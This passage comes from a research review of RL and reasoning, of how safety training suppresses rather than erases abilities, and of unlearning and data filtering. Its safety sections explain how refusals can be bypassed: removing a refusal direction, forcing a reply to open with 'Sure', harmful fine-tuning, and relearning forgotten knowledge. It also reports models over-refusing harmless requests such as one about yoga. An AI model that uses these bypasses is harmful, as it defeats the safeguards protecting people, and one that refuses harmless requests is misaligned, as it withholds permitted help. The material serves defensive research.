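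When the researchers fine-tuned the model on worked solutions before applying RL, the RL lowered pass@32. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning causes the narrowing, but it can't be the only cause, because Yue and colleagues still found narrowing when they applied RL directly to base models in their mathematics experiments. The two sets of results may be compatible, since a base model that trails the RL-trained model at $k = 32$ could still overtake it at $k = 256$.

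Applying RL directly worked less well on harder, competition-style problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to pretraining increased the gain from RL much more than making the model four times larger did. This again suggests that RL depends on the model having already learned relevant material.

If a model can't solve a hard problem on its own, a developer can train it on a few worked solutions before applying RL. Cai and colleagues gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem. They chose 10 problems that it had solved only after many attempts and 10 that it hadn't solved at all, trained it on a teacher's solutions to those 20, and then applied RL. They repeated this for three rounds. Across five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the original models, while ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. RL alone didn't produce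 this gain, but the models needed very little outside help, just 20 teacher solutions per round.

Most of this evidence comes from small models solving a problem in one response. *KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, describes using RL to train the much larger GLM-4.5-Air to search a collection of documents, read the results and search again, for up to 200 steps on some tasks. On biomedical reports, each of three rounds of training raised the model's best score in $k$ attempts, for every $k$ up to 16. The final model's best of two attempts beat the original model's best of 16.

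In a separate experiment, the original model failed some questions on all 16 attempts, and after RL it solved 37.2% of these at least once. The training excluded these questions, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. But 16 failures don't prove that a model can't solve a question. If it succeeds on 5% of attempts, it will fail 16 times in a row 44% of the time, so the original model would probably have solved some of these questions on further attempts, without RL.

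*KARL* also finds that RL made the model better at summarising its own notes, which it has to do on long searches to make room for more. When the RL-trained model wrote the summaries and the original model did the searching, accuracy rose from the original model's 0.44 to 0.54. Swapping the two roles gave 0.46. Most of the gain therefore depended on better selection of what to keep in the summaries.

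### What one success in many attempts shows

Some right answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers on the hardest problems the models had solved. For the base model, they found at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 grade-school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests. Luck probably inflates the base models' scores somewhat but doesn't explain most of their successes.

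Whether a solution counts as "already in" the base model depends on how many attempts the researcher allows. The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so with enough attempts the model would eventually write any text, including a proof far beyond its ability.

This matters most for long tasks. Suppose RL raises the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 99%, and any mistake ruins the task.

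| Length of task | pass@1 before → after | pass@256 before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 12% → 82% | 100% → 100% |
| 200 steps | 0% → 13% | 0% → 100% |

The table rounds to the nearest percent. The same improvement looks like sharpening on the short task and expansion on the long one. Before training, the model would need more than a billion attempts, on average, to finish the 200-step task once. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so the effect is usually less extreme, but it may partly explain why the search agents showed expansion and the models solving contest problems mostly didn't.

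Du and colleagues found a possible sign of this kind of reliability inside a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They identified a small set of internal features that the model needs for arithmetic. Disabling them cut the RL model's accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%. These features stayed active throughout the RL model's solutions but faded during the base model's. Holding them at a fixed level in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that RL had added. RL therefore seems to have changed how the model sustains a calculation, rather than just switching on a dormant feature.

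A rise in pass@k can also be misleading. The original GLM-4.5-Air often used all 200 steps without settling on an answer, and RL made its searches shorter. If RL had taught the model only to stop and answer, its best score could have risen at every $k$ even if it searched no better. This objection applies less to the 100-million-parameter models, because their pretraining problems already had the same format as the test.

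The right value of $k$ depends on how the model will be used. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a base model 256 times and keep the one program that works. When a task has no such check, an ability is useful mainly if it is reliable. A doctor who asks for a diagnosis, for example, has no test to pick out the one right answer among 255 wrong ones.

### Whether combining old skills counts as teaching

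Before RL, the 100-million-parameter models could do each operation in a 20-operation problem, but they almost never completed the whole sequence, even in 128 attempts. If RL combines operations that a model already knows, this could count as either teaching a new skill or eliciting an existing one.

One view is that reinforcement learning elicits reasoning skill the model already had, because every step of the solution was already available and a user could have got the same answer by splitting the problem into short pieces. The other view is that it teaches a new skill, because most skills are combinations of simpler ones, and having the simpler skills doesn't guarantee being able to combine them. For example, knowing how every chess piece moves isn't enough to play chess well, and some models can recall two facts but can't use them together.

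The second argument is stronger, at least for the controlled study. Jain and colleagues define a capability over a range of inputs. Before RL, the model was reliable only on shorter problems, and after RL it was reliable over a wider range. It had therefore learned a new skill, though a much smaller one than arithmetic.

For an ordinary model, prompting can help show whether a skill was there before RL. If a few general examples are enough to bring out the whole chain of reasoning, the model already had the skill. If someone else has to write a plan for each problem, the model lacked the skill of planning. In a comparison by Du and colleagues, adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised a base model's score on grade-school problems from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the 76.0% it reached with RL. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised its score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while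 RL raised it to 61.4%. The examples therefore produced nearly all of RL's gain on the easy problems but only about a third of it on the hard ones.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need worked solutions to hard problems, as long as the model sometimes succeeds and a program can recognise success. This matters for safety because someone who couldn't write a solution to a harmful task might still be able to check one.

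### Why these studies don't set a limit for frontier systems

Most of the detailed experiments used small models and short training runs.

| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Amount of RL | Largest $k$ | pass@k at that $k$, compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 32 billion | 832 steps for one of the coding models | 1,024 | Lower |
| Zhang, Lu and colleagues | 8 billion | 460 steps for the 4-billion model | 256 | About equal |
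| Zhang, Neubig and Yue | 0.1 billion | 200,000 samples | 128 | Higher on problems longer than those in pretraining |
| Bansal and colleagues | 4 billion | Until scores stopped improving | 32 | Higher on grade-school problems, if RL came first |
| Cai and colleagues | 8 billion | Three rounds, with a teacher's help | 256 | Higher |
| *KARL* | 110 billion | Three rounds | 16 | Higher (best score) |

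Frontier developers use far more RL than this, and Lambert says its share of training is growing. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer RL would eventually take a model beyond its base. There is already some evidence from small models that length matters, since the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved mainly in format at first and in reasoning later. The search agent was also still improving in its third round.

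*Ring-Zero* (2026), the most relevant evidence on scale, describes RL on a base model with a trillion parameters. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Both sides can therefore cite this run, since RL seemed to expand the model's abilities first and sharpen them afterwards. But the paper describes even the early gains as unlocking abilities dormant since pretraining, so a rise in pass@1024 doesn't settle whether RL taught the model anything.

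The levelling off is also weak evidence of a ceiling. It happened in one model with one training recipe, and a developer whose model stops improving can change the recipe. The small-model studies suggest several changes, such as choosing problems at the edge of what the model can solve, adding a few worked solutions to problems it can't solve, or pretraining on more relevant text. A frontier developer can use all of these together and repeat them as the model improves.

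## How safety training suppresses behaviour

A developer who trains a model to refuse help with fraud wants to stop it from doing something it can already do. Researchers who have looked inside models after this kind of training have mostly found that it suppresses the behaviour but leaves the knowledge in place.

Jain and colleagues gave the best-known explanation, which is that fine-tuning usually leaves a capability intact and just adds a wrapper around it. They tested this on models simple enough that they knew exactly what each one had learned.

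### Counting the wrong letter

Jain and colleagues built two kinds of model so that they would know which capabilities each started with. They made some with Tracr, which translates a short program, such as one that counts the letter "a" in a string, directly into a network's weights. They trained others, with about 3 million parameters, to do tasks such as counting a letter or finding its position in strings from an artificial grammar.

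They then fine-tuned these models to count the letter "b" instead. In some of the training sets for the grammar models, every string had exactly one more "b" than it had "a"s, which gave the model a shortcut. If $f(x)$ is the old count of "a"s in string $x$, the model can get every training answer right with

$$g(f(x)) = f(x) + 1$$

The wrapper here is $g$, which adds 1. For a string with four "a"s and five "b"s, the old count is 4 and the model correctly answers 5. It wrongly gives the same answer for a string with four "a"s and nine "b"s.

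Jain and colleagues call a capability strongly relevant to a new task if building on it works for the whole task, and weakly relevant if building on it works only for the training examples. For example, counting "a"s is weakly relevant to counting "b"s. Spotting words like "not" is weakly relevant to judging film reviews, because a review that calls a film "definitely not bad" may be favourable.

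Whether a model took the shortcut depended on its pretraining. When 0.1% of the counting problems in pretraining asked about "b", the fine-tuned model did well only on strings that fitted the pattern. When 30% asked about "b", the model learned to count "b"s properly, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings didn't fit the pattern.

### Is the old count still there?

Models that had learned the shortcut often failed when asked to count "a"s. Jain and colleagues used three tests to find out whether the models had lost the ability, because any single test can be misleading.

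- **Pruning.** They deleted the neurons that most interfered with counting "a"s. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to bring the ability back, and the model got worse at counting "b"s.
- **Probing.** A linear probe could usually still read the number of "a"s from the activations, at about the same layers as in the original model.
- **Brief retraining.** They trained the models to count "a"s again. Models with a strongly relevant capability recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with a weakly relevant one took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count only "b"s needed 4,500 steps and a larger step size.

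These models had lost the old count as a side effect, whereas safety training suppresses behaviour on purpose. So the researchers also trained models to give a wrong answer whenever the prompt asked for the number of "a"s. A probe could still read the right answer from these models, and retraining restored it about as quickly as before.

In another experiment, researchers pretrained a model with three different markers that all meant "count", then fine-tuned it to count "b"s using only one of them. The model could no longer count "a"s when given that marker, but it still counted them perfectly with either of the others, provided that pretraining had included enough practice with "b". An unusual prompt can get past a real model's refusals in much the same way if the safety training never covered that kind of prompt.

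The old capability didn't always survive fine-tuning. Compiled models could recover it after fine-tuning with a step size of 0.01, but not with a step size of 0.1. Training with small steps therefore tends to produce wrappers, while larger steps can overwrite the capability.

### From toy models to children's stories

In a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues trained a 91-million-parameter model to write children's stories with requested features, such as a plot twist, and then trained it to stop writing twists. When they simply left twists out of the fine-tuning stories, the model still wrote them at least 44% of the time when asked. A stricter method, which also paired requests for a twist with stories that had none, cut the rate to 12%. The researchers then retrained this model on stories with twists, and did the same with a model that had never seen any.

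| Retraining steps | Stories with a twist, after suppression | Stories with a twist, model that never saw any |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The suppressed model recovered faster, as the wrapper account predicts. But nearly every percentage in the researchers' table is a multiple of one-sixteenth, so each figure may come from only about 16 stories. The loss is better evidence, because the model never trained on twists didn't reach as low a loss on these stories even after all the retraining. Probes also found little change in the information about whether a story contained a twist. But the probes test whether a model can recognise a twist, and it might do that without being able to write one.

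These experiments show that fine-tuning can make an ability seem to disappear while leaving it nearly intact, but they can't show how often this happens in large models. Wrappers are more likely in a large model because it has many more capabilities for them to build on. But its safety training covers thousands of situations over many rounds, and might change more than a few neurons.

### Bypassing toxic language

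Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a real language model, GPT-2 medium, which has about 355 million parameters. They trained it to avoid toxic language with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of a preferred text $y^+$ and a rejected text $y^-$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)}\right)$$

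Here $p_0$ is the probability of a text under the original model, $p$ is its probability under the current model, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more probable, and the rejected text less probable, relative to the original model.

Safety training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies. The weights barely changed, including those that made toxic words more probable. Small changes spread over earlier layers shifted the activations so that they triggered these weights less often. When the researchers made a few of the toxic components easier to trigger, the score rose to 0.458, so the training had bypassed the ability without removing it.

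In Lee and colleagues' study, training made many tiny changes across the model, whereas the wrappers in the toy models were concentrated in a few places. They suspect the changes were small and spread out because the training discouraged moving far from the original model.

The earlier study's explanation of how the bypass works was incomplete. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They set the toxic neurons in each original model to their post-DPO activations, which reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across nearly all the neurons. Around half of these shifts reduced toxicity and the others increased it, with a net reduction. As in the earlier study, the weights hardly changed. Both studies therefore support suppression,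 but in the newer models no small set of neurons accounted for most of it.

### A direction for refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that, in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, a single direction in the activations largely controlled refusal. Such a simple mechanism is surprising because refusing a request seems more complicated than avoiding rude words, since the model has to judge what the user wants. The models stopped refusing most harmful requests when the direction was removed, and refused harmless ones when it was added. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

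Like the earlier example of steering a model away from refusing, this is strong evidence that safety training had only suppressed the model's ability to write the harmful replies.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests and of unclear ones, and found a distinct direction for each. The directions shared a common core, and steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. According to *Minionese* (2026), other researchers have found families of directions that can control refusal. A single direction therefore describes well what a simple intervention can do, but it doesn't fully describe the mechanism.

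### The first few words of a reply

Safety training can also be shallow in the sense that it mainly affects how a reply begins. The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Suppose a model begins a harmful reply with "Sure" 80% of the time and then continues harmfully 90% of the time:

$$0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$$

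Training that cuts the probability of "Sure" to 0.1%, and changes nothing else, lowers the product to

$$0.001 \times 0.9 = 0.0009$$

The model now looks very safe, but if anything causes its reply to begin with "Sure", it still goes on to write harmful content 90% of the time.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that real models resemble this example. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On harmful replies, its token probabilities differed from those of its base model mainly in the first few tokens. When the researchers started the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Pretraining had already taught the base model how a refusal continues, so safety training only had to make the opening more probable.

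Ordinary safety training does little to teach the model more than this. The refusals people write as training examples almost never begin by complying. In RL, once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it produces few partly harmful replies for the reward to penalise.

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen the safety training with 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When a reply already had a harmful opening of 5 to 40 tokens, the chat model continued harmfully 42% to 57% of the time before this training and less than 5% of the time afterwards. The quality of its ordinary answers fell only slightly, with their win rate against a reference model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

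*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages made unsafe text less probable at nearly every position in the reply. The total effect over the reply was about three times that of standard DPO. Shallow refusals therefore seem to result from how developers have usually trained models, and better training can extend the suppression at least somewhat further into the reply.

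### Three training methods compared

Even when a refusal extends through the whole reply, it might depend on one fragile part of the network. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) examined this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* by training three base models with 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. They used ordinary SFT, SFT on examples that reason about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, which, like DPO, trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

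In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of disguised harmful requests that got a harmful reply. The second is the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model refused. Lower is better for both.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56%, 6% | 59%, 0% | 51%, 17% |
| SFT | 48%, 60% | 44%, 36% | 35%, 62% |
| SFT with reasoning | 45%, 43% | 39%, 1% | 37%, 24% |
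| ORPO | 22%, 34% | 3%, 32% | 19%, 32% |

ORPO was the best at preventing harmful replies, but it also made every model refuse about a third of the harmless requests. Reasoning examples worked very well for Gemma on harmless requests, but much less well for Llama.

The methods also produced different mechanisms. In all three models, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from the reasoning method. In Llama, one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) had the largest effect after SFT, while the effect was more spread out after ORPO. These differences seem to conflict with *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), in which a refusal direction from a model after SFT still worked after nearly all the other safety training methods tested, across four model families. The results are compatible if the first round of safety training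 sets up a refusal mechanism and later rounds mostly keep it.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for three properties that they think safe models should have:

- refusal spread over many components
- safety that developers can strengthen without reducing the model's general ability
- behaviour that developers can correct with small, local edits

No method provided all three. For example, ORPO spread refusal evenly across Gemma's components, but adjusting a single component then failed to fix the model's excessive refusals. Steering whole layers reduced those refusals from 31% to 20%. The reasoning method made Gemma easier to correct, but Gemma's replies took more computation. In Llama, stronger steering towards refusal ruined general ability whatever the training method. Scores on a knowledge test fell from about 30% to between 0% and 4%.

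Spreading refusal across many redundant parts of a model makes it harder to correct, because a developer who edits one part won't change the behaviour much. Making refusal easy to correct also has a drawback in an open-weight model, since an attacker can make small edits too.

ORPO needs paired answers, so the comparison used different prompts for it than for the other two methods, and some of its apparent advantage may come from the data. The study also didn't test RL in which a model learns from its own new answers. None of the three methods provided all three properties, but this doesn't show that no training can, because frontier developers can combine such RL with reasoning, preference training and separate filters.

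### Why suppression can be the right aim

A model often needs information about harm in order to avoid causing it, which is a reason to suppress dangerous knowledge rather than delete it. If a parent asks whether two cleaning products are safe to mix, the model can't answer reliably without information on which mixtures produce toxic gas. A model that moderates a forum has to recognise slurs it should never write. A model can also refuse a disguised request for help with fraud only if it detects that the request is about fraud.

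Models seem to represent harm separately from the decision to refuse. *Minionese* describes experiments in which a model's activations still marked a request as harmful after an attack had stopped the model from refusing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that this internal signal can become clearer as a harmful reply continues. A developer could use the signal to stop the reply partway through, which wouldn't be possible if training had removed the model's understanding of harm.

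*HARC* (2026) proposes tying refusal more closely to recognition of harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge most in the late layers, and the paper suggests that some attacks succeed by weakening refusal there while the model still recognises the harm. Models can also fail to recognise harm, and *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates alone can't distinguish this from a failure to refuse after recognising it. Better safety data may be needed when the model doesn't recognise harm, while a model that recognises it but doesn't refuse needs a stronger link from recognition to refusal.

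This argument for suppression is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. A model needs some biology to recognise a request for instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, but it doesn't need to be able to write correct instructions. Suppression is usually a better aim than removal for general knowledge that people mostly use for good purposes. For a narrow procedure with few legitimate uses, a developer has good reason to want to remove the details, although doing so reliably is difficult.

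### When suppression is robust enough

How robust suppression needs to be depends first on how much damage a single failure could do. If a model's refusals fail once in 10,000 attempts, that is a very good rate for insults, since a rare insult does little harm. But an attacker who automates 10,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one set of working instructions for a weapon could do serious harm. A company that hosts its own model can lower this risk by limiting attempts, checking replies with a second model and banning users who keep trying.

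Later training can weaken suppression, even if that training has nothing to do with safety. In one experiment by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%. The same training barely affected a Gemma model. Because the effect varies between models, a customer who adapts a model needs to test its refusals again.

A company that runs the fine-tuning for its customers can protect the model's refusals by changing the loss. Qi and colleagues used a loss that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens of a reply. After fine-tuning on the summarising task, the rate of harmful replies rose only to 3.2%, and the model learned the task nearly as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. This protection works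 only if the company controls the training, because someone who has downloaded the weights can use any loss.

Later training can also suppress safe behaviour. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) examined four models that had become less safe after training on long chains of reasoning. This training had masked their original safety mechanisms without removing them. Reactivating the mechanisms made the models much safer without reducing their reasoning performance. A developer whose model starts complying with harmful requests after an update may therefore be able to restore its refusals without repeating all of the safety training.

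## Removing knowledge after training, or never teaching it

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights. A developer who doesn't want it there can train the finished model to forget it, which researchers call unlearning, or keep it out of the pretraining text. Developers may also want to exclude or remove personal data and copyrighted books, because privacy laws in Europe and California let people demand the deletion of their data, and authors have sued AI companies for training on their books.

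### What unlearning aims for

The ideal result is the model the developer would get by retraining from scratch without the unwanted text. Retraining for every removal request would cost far too much. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a single GPT-4 training run at more than $100 million. Unlearning methods therefore start from the existing model and try to approximate the retrained one. They use a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and usually a retain set, with examples of what it should keep.

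Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of success. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had dated from 1949 instead, and the training text had said so. If unlearning really removes the date, the final weights should carry no predictable trace of which year was true. With $Y$ for the year and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning, the mutual information between them is zero:

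$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

This applies only to facts that nobody could guess. A model retrained without the founding date could still infer that the organisation wasn't founded a million years ago.

### The main methods

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards, raising the loss on the forget set. This tends to damage the rest of the model, so a common version, gradient difference, also trains normally on the retain set:

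$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

Raising a loss has no natural stopping point. Ordinary training pushes less on an answer as it becomes more probable, but raising the loss pushes harder against an answer as it becomes less probable, so the push is strongest on answers the model no longer gives.

Lu and colleagues asked which of an invented novelist's books best reflects his father's work as a radiologist. A model retrained without the novelist's data made up a plausible title, "The X-Ray of Shadows". A reply of "keen keen keen keen" scored better on the measure that gradient ascent minimises, because the original model assigned it a lower probability.

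Negative preference optimisation (NPO) gives the loss a floor. It adapts the DPO loss used in safety training, keeping only the part about the rejected answer:

$$L = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability of the unwanted answer under the current model, and $p_0(y)$ is its probability under the original. As the ratio $p(y)/p_0(y)$ falls, the loss approaches zero, and so does its gradient with respect to the answer's log-probability. With $\beta = 1$, that gradient is about 2% of its initial size once the answer is a hundredth as probable as before. Lu and colleagues object that NPO still favours improbable text, which may be gibberish. Some researchers instead use the full DPO loss, with "I don't know" as the preferred answer. This produces fluent replies but is very close to ordinary refusal training.

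Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles activations instead of penalising answers:

$$L = \lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

The first term pushes the activations for a forget example $x_f$ towards a random direction $u$, scaled by $c$, so that later layers receive noise. The second keeps the activations for a retain example $x_r$ close to those of the original model, $h_0(x_r)$.

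### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

After unlearning, a model usually does badly on questions about the forget set, but the knowledge may be suppressed rather than removed. A common test is to train the model on the forgotten facts and see whether they return. *BLADE* (2026) reports very good forgetting scores for its unlearning method, but worse scores after this retraining. The result is hard to interpret because training on a fact can also teach it again.

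Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids this problem. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help in guessing the year of another, so a large improvement on the held-out facts must come from information still in the weights. To check this, they ran the same test with random birthdays on a model that had never learned them. The model got at most 31% of the held-out birthdays right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions.

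The researchers tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached with the same retraining. That figure applies to unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on the retain set to 25%, retraining still restored high accuracy on the forgotten years.

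A single change that hides all the facts would explain why restoring some of them also restores the rest. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might therefore pass this test without removing any of them.

Facts taught through fine-tuning were a partial exception. When the researchers taught a model random birthdays and then made it unlearn them, recovery was below 35% after gradient difference and wrong-answer training, but still high after RMU. Many unlearning benchmarks use newly taught facts like these, so they may make a method look more robust than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

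TOFU, a standard benchmark for unlearning, has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model first learns them all and then unlearns a few authors. Two studies from 2026 found that even on this benchmark, much of the unlearned material was still in the weights.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, studied which kinds of harmless text bring forgotten answers back. Earlier research had suggested that text on the same topic was more effective, but had compared texts after different amounts of training. When Yoon and colleagues equalised the amount of training, most of that advantage disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, even the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as text on the topic.

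Researchers made Llama-2-7B unlearn 10 authors from the TOFU benchmark, then tested whether further training would bring back the authors' full names. They trained some copies of the unlearned model on other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and other copies on questions asking for the full names of different authors. When the model had unlearned through 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors restored none of the forgotten names, while training on questions about different authors, which were worded like the test questions, restored them quickly. Since the questions about different authors never mentioned the forgotten ones, the forgotten names must still have been in the weights. NPO and a third unlearning method showed the same pattern.

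The questions about the same authors contained the forgotten names, so their failure is surprising. The reversal curse may be part of the reason, because these questions go from a name to a birthplace and the test goes from a birthplace to a name. But Yoon and colleagues also found that unlearning had mostly suppressed the wording that the answers share, such as "The full name of the author is", and had affected the names much less. Training on similar sentences restores the wording, and the name can then follow. When they rephrased the forget set's questions in many ways before unlearning, the names no longer came back after 50 steps. The model's average score on the authors it was supposed to remember also rose from 0.16 to 0.31.

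Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, recovered unlearned answers by steering, without retraining. They taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B about the fictional authors in TOFU, using data translated into five languages, then used DPO to train the models to give "I don't know" answers about 1% of those authors. Activations in the early and middle layers stayed similar after unlearning, and most of the change was in the late layers.

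To build a steering direction, the researchers made a separate copy of the model unlearn different authors from those the first copy had unlearned, and recorded how its activations changed. Subtracting that change from the first copy's activations recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Random directions recovered much less. The steering direction came from other authors, so it couldn't have supplied the answers. These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers chose the steering strength that worked best on the forgotten questions.

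Both studies used small forget sets, but they support the same conclusion as the 2024 test. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) sorts unlearning into three levels and puts most gradient-based methods in the lowest, behavioural suppression.

### Distilling into a fresh model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that matching the answers of a model retrained without the unwanted data isn't enough for unlearning to succeed. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages, until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. When both models later trained on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

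The researchers also trained a model with random starting weights to match the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The two models trained to match the outputs therefore behaved the same, but only the one that started from the bilingual weights still had machinery for Korean that further training could reactivate. The result was the same for multiplication and division in models trained on arithmetic.

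This suggests that a developer can unlearn in the ordinary way, then train a fresh model to imitate the result, which is a form of distillation. The fresh model learns from outputs that no longer show the unwanted ability, and it does not start from the old weights. In these experiments, distilled models resisted relearning far better than models that had only been unlearned, and sometimes nearly as well as models trained on filtered data. The result depends on how well the unlearning works. Distillation was less effective after RMU, which did a poor job of separating multiplication from addition.

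Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and then repairing them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. A larger $\alpha$ slows relearning but makes the repair take longer. At its strongest, this method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much computing power and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

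For a frontier model, 60% of a full training run is still very expensive. A cheaper trial on Gemma-2-2B, with questions related to biological and cyber weapons, made relearning harder but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average. Some other methods had a similar trade-off in that trial. Lee and colleagues suspect that too little repair training was the cause, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and for them, unlearning before distillation adds little cost.

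### Filtering the pretraining text

Filtering the training data is meant to keep a model from learning something in the first place, so that there is nothing to reactivate later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, traces some of the interest in filtering to the finding that safety training often adds only a wrapper around what the model has already learned.

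In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest open tests of filtering. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text related to biological threats and some without it. Their filter looks for words from a list, such as "pathogen", and sends any document with at least two of them to a small classifier, which decides whether to remove it. Filtering this way took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

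The researchers measured the effect with questions on harmless biology, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. When the questions didn't come with a list of possible answers, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their scores outside biology didn't fall.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that, like RMU, disrupts activations on harmful material. The two performed about equally well in ordinary tests. But training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens about the filtered subject, more than ten times as much as the methods applied after pretraining could.

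Filtering whole documents also removes harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This reduced medical ability as much as filtering documents did, with less damage to other abilities. It worked better in larger models, and in the largest, learning medicine took 7,000 times as much computing power. The researchers could still train the filtered models to behave as they wanted on medical questions, which partly answers the worry that a model needs knowledge of a subject to handle it safely.

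Filters also miss some of the material they are meant to catch. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines unwanted knowledge to chosen weights during pretraining, so that a developer can remove those weights afterwards. The method handled mislabelled documents better than filtering did, but made training less efficient.

Some developers already filter their pretraining data, though not always for dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal information and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future training runs.

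### Adding suppression during pretraining

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of the documents that filtering would discard as examples of what the model should not learn. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical documents from a pretraining corpus, which made up a fifth of its tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on the rest, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents.

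They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicted new PubMed text as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered data. At every model size, this took more than twice as many PubMed tokens as it did after filtering alone or after filtering followed by RMU.

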